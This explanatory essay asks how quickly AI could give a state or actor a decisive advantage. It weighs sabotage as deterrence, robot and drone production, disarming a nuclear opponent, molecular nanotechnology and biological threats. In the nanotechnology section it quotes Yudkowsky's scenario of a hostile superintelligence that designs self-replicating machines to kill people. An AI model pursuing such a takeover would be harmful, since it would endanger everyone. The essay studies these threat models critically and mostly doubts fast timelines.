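The saboteurs cannot rehearse on the real target either, but they need much less certainty than someone planning a nuclear first strike, because they only have to delay the project and can try again if they fail. Training runs also go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the developer may not realise that anyone interfered, and the saboteurs may not know whether they succeeded.

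This kind of deterrence works only if rivals act in time. Pimpale points out that sabotage comes too late once the leader has trained AI systems good enough to give it an overwhelming lead. A missile silo is visible from space, but an existing data centre looks the same from outside after AI agents take over the research there. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report on a project without revealing its secrets.

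Nuclear weapons also protect the leader's data centres. A country that bombed data centres in the United States or China would risk the same retaliation that stops those two from attacking each other, so such threats are not very believable. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because secret sabotage is easier. Sabotage requires getting into the leader's computers or recruiting its staff. A leader whose AI is good enough at finding flaws in its systems might shut rivals out before they know how far behind they are.

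## How long would routes that need new physical things take?

An actor with a large lead in AI could also try to build what its rivals lack, such as a robot army or a working missile shield. Some forecasters expect such things very soon after AI overtakes human researchers. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes one of them, Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a large population of superhuman AI systems would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two.

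Epoch AI argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but have barely considered how difficult each technology is to develop. It proposes that researchers precisely define one technology, state their assumptions about the AI, and then estimate how long development would take or what resources it would need. The assumptions should include what the AI can do, how many AI workers there are, how fast they work and which machines they control.

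Nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, but Epoch AI thinks researchers can start with an easier case to picture, such as a billion AI systems that each match the best human experts. If these systems could build a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. Otherwise, the estimate would at least show which further ability the forecast depends on.

### What a calculation can show in advance

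The proposal builds on exploratory engineering, which means using known physics to work out how people could build something that is still beyond their means. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, derived the speed that a rocket can gain:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel)

A rocket needs roughly 9 kilometres a second to reach orbit, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the fuelled rocket must weigh about eight times as much as the empty one. With gunpowder, whose exhaust speed is about 1 kilometre a second, it would need to weigh 8,000 times as much. Tsiolkovsky could therefore tell that liquid fuel might work and gunpowder would not, 41 years before the first rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years early with his plan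 to relay radio and telephone signals around the world through three satellites above the equator.

Epoch AI acknowledges that it selected these examples, and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. The successes show that something was possible, but not how long it would take. Tsiolkovsky's formula doesn't explain how to keep a combustion chamber from melting, which engineers had to learn by testing engines. An estimate of how long AI would take must also include this kind of testing.

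An estimate of how long these routes take also has to separate research from building. Better reasoning can shorten research a great deal if few tests depend on one another, but it does less to speed up construction work such as pouring concrete. The two stages can overlap, since someone in a hurry can start building before the research is complete.

| Route | What research still has to achieve | What the actor then has to build |
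|---|---|---|
| Robot industry and autonomous weapons | AI that handles objects as well as people do | Factories, power supplies and millions of robots |
| Disarming a nuclear opponent | Ways to find submarines, and much cheaper interceptors | Many satellites and up to 100,000 interceptors |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Nearly everything beyond placing a few atoms | Perhaps only one machine, if it can copy itself |
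| Biological weapons | Unclear from public evidence | Little, because a pathogen spreads by itself |

### Robots that build robots

The research for a robot industry may be the easiest of the four. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so skilled physical work depends more on good control than on better robot hands. Tests are also quick, since a robot that drops a cup can try again in seconds.

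Building new physical things takes longer. In Forethought's *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that a fully automated industry could at first double about once a year. Growth would then speed up as manufacturers improve with practice, and they expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubles after every three, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each, so the number of robots would grow 512-fold in about five years. The same growth would take two years if the rate doubled after every doubling, and seven years if it doubled after every five.

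Binder reaches a similar starting rate from American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that robots and computers do all the work but that nobody invents anything. An economy that reinvested everything it produced could then double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, he shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months by allowing cheaper, short-lived equipment and production methods from earlier decades.

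These figures are for an economy that already consists mostly of mines, machine shops and robot factories. Today's economy mostly serves consumers, and Binder expects its total output to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

In a race between states, the slow start gives the trailing state time to respond. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, including of weapons. But if two equally large countries follow his path for electricity and one starts two years earlier, the leader generates perhaps 1.4 times as much as its rival after four years and twice as much after six. The ratio reaches four only when both countries double every year, so the full advantage takes more than six years to appear. Even then, fourfold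 production might not be decisive if the rival has nuclear weapons.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) looked at the first years in more detail, assuming that ordinary people run the factories. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries.

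The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year and a typical humanoid needs six, so current output is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any. But reducers are far easier to make than chips, because they need no clean rooms and their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres.

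If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They leave out the effect of robots helping to build robots, which would speed up later growth but do little to speed up the first wave.

### How fast could the power supply grow?

A reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that solar-powered factories could not double as fast as the article suggested, because making the panels takes so much energy. Binder examines this limit in *The AI industrial explosion part 4*. A power system's energy payback time is the time it takes to generate the energy used to make it. If all its output went into making new panels, the system would double in 0.69 times its payback time (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). In Binder's model, a power industry based on current solar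 panels has a payback time of 1.6 years, so it cannot double in less than about 13 months.

He then designs a system to grow as fast as possible. The panels are a thin plastic film that machines roll out over the ground, like the sheets farmers use to cover soil. They are designed to last one year instead of 25, because most of a normal panel's mass is there to protect it for decades. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the payback time falls to about ten days, which would allow a doubling in a week. The energy needed to build the factories and the time materials spend in them raise the doubling time to 16 days. Across several designs, it stays between about ten days and a month, even with 12 days of delay at every link in the supply chain.

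This estimate covers only building, and the research would take additional time. Binder explicitly allows for decades of engineering advances. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing material that manufacturers do not yet use in this form at scale. The batteries' catalyst has to last a year but has only worked for hundreds of hours in tests. Showing that a film lasts a year outdoors takes a year, unless a faster ageing test can reliably predict the result. Showing that a panel lasts 25 years would take much longer, so building short-lived panels also shortens the research.

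Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips could limit growth more than energy does, because they have longer supply chains and their limits are harder to calculate from physics.

One reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* also thought chip production could plausibly be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chipmaking is a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could offset long construction times by building more factories. If chip factories take three years to build and the economy doubles every year, companies must start building enough factories today to make eight times as many chips as they now need. This is possible in a model, but much harder for an industry with only one supplier of its most advanced lithography scanners. Binder acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail.

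Another reader asked who would buy all these goods, since no household needs a new car every other day. Others answered that an arms race has no natural limit and that governments could use almost any amount of production. The objection is therefore weaker for a state that seeks dominance than for an ordinary economy.

A person who shared Forethought's podcast interview with Binder remarked that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair, because his tables cover the flow of steel and electricity but not whether governments would permit such growth or how soon AI could do all the work.

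### Autonomous weapons

An actor could probably multiply small drones faster than any other physical weapon. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 16 million drones were produced in 2025, most of them civilian. They think production could reach 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. Drone makers can also expand before anyone builds a large factory. Production of the small piloted drones used in Ukraine began in artisan workshops and grew to more than two million a year.

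Drone experiments are also quick to repeat. An engineer can crash a drone in the morning and fly a changed version the next day. But field tests are less realistic than war, because a real enemy jams signals, hides and changes its methods. Armies that are already fighting therefore get better feedback than a laboratory can, and an actor planning a surprise attack can't get that feedback.

Large numbers of drones could decide a war against a state with weak defences. They would not stop a nuclear-armed state from retaliating, so an actor would need something else to overpower one.

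### Disarming a nuclear opponent

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* examines whether AI could help a state destroy nearly all of an opponent's nuclear weapons and intercept the rest. His scenario is set between 2032 and 2038 and assumes AI that does most programming and routine office work but is not necessarily superintelligent. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt such a strike. The analysis is qualitative because much of the necessary information is secret.

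Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible version. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and most of their submarines in port, so the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. It would also have to hit everything else before the opponent's leaders could assess the warning and respond.

Some weapons would probably survive, so the plan depends on missile defence. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55% chance of a hit. If the US fires four interceptors at each missile and their failures are independent, the chance of stopping a missile is about 96%. The supply would run out after 11 missiles, and the chance of stopping all 11 is 63%.

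Pimpale thinks much cheaper production could allow thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. The number in orbit is large because satellites in low orbit keep moving, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from the missiles to help.

SpaceX took about six and a half years, from 2019 to 2025, to launch its first 10,000 Starlink internet satellites. Launching 100,000 interceptors in five years would require about 13 times that average rate. Larger rockets would help, but someone also has to make the interceptors, and satellites in low orbit need replacing every few years. Pimpale expects the whole effort to take two to five years once a state has a sufficient lead in AI. Five years seems possible with a highly automated industry, but two would leave little time to fix problems.

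The research also involves tests that nobody can do on a computer. To find submarines from space or with underwater drones, engineers must pick out faint signals in a sea that changes with weather and season. A state can practise on its own submarines, but a rival's may be quieter or behave differently. Pimpale accepts that even infinitely capable AI would eventually stop speeding up this research, because people could not run the experiments fast enough.

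This weakens his argument that an attacker with better AI would answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could produce the next one. If each answer requires a month of trials at sea, thinking 100 times faster does not let the attacker answer 100 times faster. Many countermeasures also need no research. A government can keep more submarines at sea and move its launchers out of their garrisons as soon as it gives the order, and Pimpale grants that it can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

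Secrecy therefore matters more to this plan than speed. The attacker could disguise its interceptors as something harmless, such as data centres in space, but the disguise would have to last for years while thousands of people worked on the project. Pimpale notes that an attacker that built openly might persuade its opponent to give in without a war. But the opponent would also have years to prepare.

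### Molecular nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build objects by bonding molecules together in exactly the right places. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers who want to develop such machines, describes a factory that might fit on a desk. It would turn simple raw materials such as natural gas into large diamond-like products with every atom in its intended place.

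Drexler argued mainly that nature already does something similar. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, holds reactive molecules in position so they join in a chosen order. He argued that artificial machines could do this with stiffer and stronger materials than living things use. In an open letter on the website of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, he compared his studies to the calculations on nuclear chain reactions that came before the Manhattan Project.

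*Grey goo is unlikely* quotes a much more alarming scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a hostile superintelligence designs diamond-like machines the size of bacteria that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. They spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood unnoticed and all strike at a set time. If such machines were possible, building them would take almost no time compared with the research. Thirty-three doublings turn one machine into more than eight billion, so at one doubling a day, making that many would take about a month.

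The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought Drexler's machines were physically impossible. C&EN's *Drexler Smalley Debate* (2003) sets out two of his objections. To control a reaction, a machine would have to hold many atoms at once, and its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not come off.

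Drexler answered that his designs have no such fingers and that enzymes work without them. Smalley replied that the machine would then need something much like an enzyme, and that this kind of chemistry needs water. Enzymes do not build diamond or silicon in water. In the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to defend the claim that controlled synthesis requires water.

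Recent experiments support Drexler on this point. CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, uses a modified scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image single atoms. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues introduced the method in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025). An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat sample, but this one moves a flat silicon chip over upright molecules, which serve as both tips and tools.

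In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used tool molecules that each carry a pair of carbon atoms. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon surface so that the pair could bond there. They moved the chip towards the tool in tiny steps until a bond formed, then pulled back so that the carbon detached from the tool. One pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. They also added a second pair on top of another, which made a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported before.

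All this happened in a vacuum, without water, at about four degrees above absolute zero. The tool usually let go, so stickiness does not rule out this reaction. Single pairs came out as intended in 184 of 197 attempts, but the most complex step in the study worked in only 27 of 32.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of tool matters. On bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. When the chemists replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, it removed silicon in all 163 attempts. The team used the modified tool to remove about ten atoms in sequence and, in one case, to correct an error by removing a stray atom.

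The researchers work for a company that holds patents and wants to sell the technology, and the underlying data are not public. But their claims are modest, and they describe the work as a prerequisite for eventual products. No one has yet shown that such a method can build a solid, three-dimensional piece of diamond, a moving part, or a machine that works without a room full of equipment, and no one has shown an artificial machine of this kind that can build a copy of itself.

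A part with a million carbon atoms would take 500,000 transfers of two atoms each. For an even chance that none fails, the failure rate would have to be about one in 700,000, almost 50,000 times lower than for the carbon pairs. Correcting errors would relax this requirement, but each correction takes time. A cube of diamond the size of a bacterium, one thousandth of a millimetre on each side, contains about 176 billion atoms. At one transfer a second, a single tool would need 2,800 years to build it. The plan therefore depends on huge numbers of tools working in parallel, and so on machines that can build more machines.

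titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, reviewed the field with help from the experimental physicist Philip Moriarty and doubted that an AI could develop such machines quickly. The review predates the new experiments, which make it out of date on what people have achieved but not on how much remains. A critic in the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* called most of the evidence irrelevant to the disagreement. The point has some force, because slow progress by a few small teams does not show what a far better reasoner could do.

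But a far better reasoner would also have to obtain its first machine. It could simulate many reactions before trying them, and small groups of atoms are easier to simulate accurately than most of chemistry. In Blue and colleagues' study, however, the calculated strengths of the two competing carbon bonds were too close to predict which would break, so the researchers had to find out by experiment. Nobody knows how many such surprises lie between a four-atom chain and a working machine, so estimates of the research time range from months to never, with little evidence to narrow them.

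Even if nanotechnology worked, it might not grow as fast as Yudkowsky's scenario suggests. Binder calculates that nanotechnology would take weeks to double its energy supply if it had to store power overnight and send it over long distances. He cannot rule out doubling times of several days for machines that do everything locally.

### Biological threats and slow defences

Biological weapons differ from the other routes because, as Chan and colleagues point out, viruses copy themselves and spread on their own, while vaccines have to be made, distributed and given to people one at a time. AI could speed up the design of both, but it can do much less to speed up delivery of the vaccine. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI.

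Designing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine instantly would have saved at most two days. Moderna settled on the design within two days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020. Regulators first approved a vaccine tested in large trials that December, and about half of the world's population was fully vaccinated by the end of 2021.

The attacker's side involves laboratory work, which takes practical skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, in which help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of laboratory tasks. This suggests that good advice alone was not enough to make beginners competent in the laboratory.

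The trial could have missed a real effect of AI. If the two groups were equal, each had about 76 people. With groups of that size, if 10% of one group finished the tasks, about 27% of the other would have to finish for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial also could not show how much AI helps experts, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from advice on what to try. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

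Unlike robots or interceptors, a pathogen used to win a decisive advantage could spread to the attacker's own population. That risk would deter most states but not every terrorist group. Also, no one could safely test beforehand how the attack would turn out.

Defenders can prepare measures that work against many diseases, such as stocks of good masks, better air filters and regular tests of sewage for unknown pathogens. These take years to build but need little research, so a government can start before it knows what the threat is.

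### Could existing factories and people shorten the wait?

Robot production would gain most from existing industry. Denain and Rivière find that American companies can convert a car plant in six to ten months, while building a new one takes two years or more. They estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 very large factories and 40,000 to 120,000 workers, a small workforce by the car industry's standards. AI could also direct these workers through a headset or phone, so production could expand before robots are skilled enough to replace them. Binder argues that if robots could do 19 of every 20 tasks, the workers they freed could do the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

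During the Second World War, converting factories sped up the growth of American fighter aircraft production from 25% a year to 2.8-fold a year. But conversion helps less when an industry barely exists. Even with government money and wartime urgency, the United States took four years to build up a synthetic rubber industry.

A state that wanted to disarm a nuclear opponent would already have missiles and submarines, and could hire existing rocket companies to launch its satellites. But no existing factory makes close to the required number of interceptors. Each outside supplier would also add people who might reveal the plan.

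Existing laboratories could help research nanotechnology but not build it. Many universities own scanning tunnelling microscopes, and an actor with enough money could run hundreds of experiments at once. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI orders custom proteins from commercial suppliers and pays someone to mix them, so it doesn't need its own laboratory. But each order takes days or weeks to arrive. If the first design failed, the AI would have to work out why from whatever the hired person could measure, then order again.

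Defenders against a pandemic can save more time by paying for factories in advance than by speeding up design. A vaccine plant that already has trained staff and materials can start production as soon as a design exists, while one that still has to be built, equipped and licensed may not be ready until the outbreak has passed.
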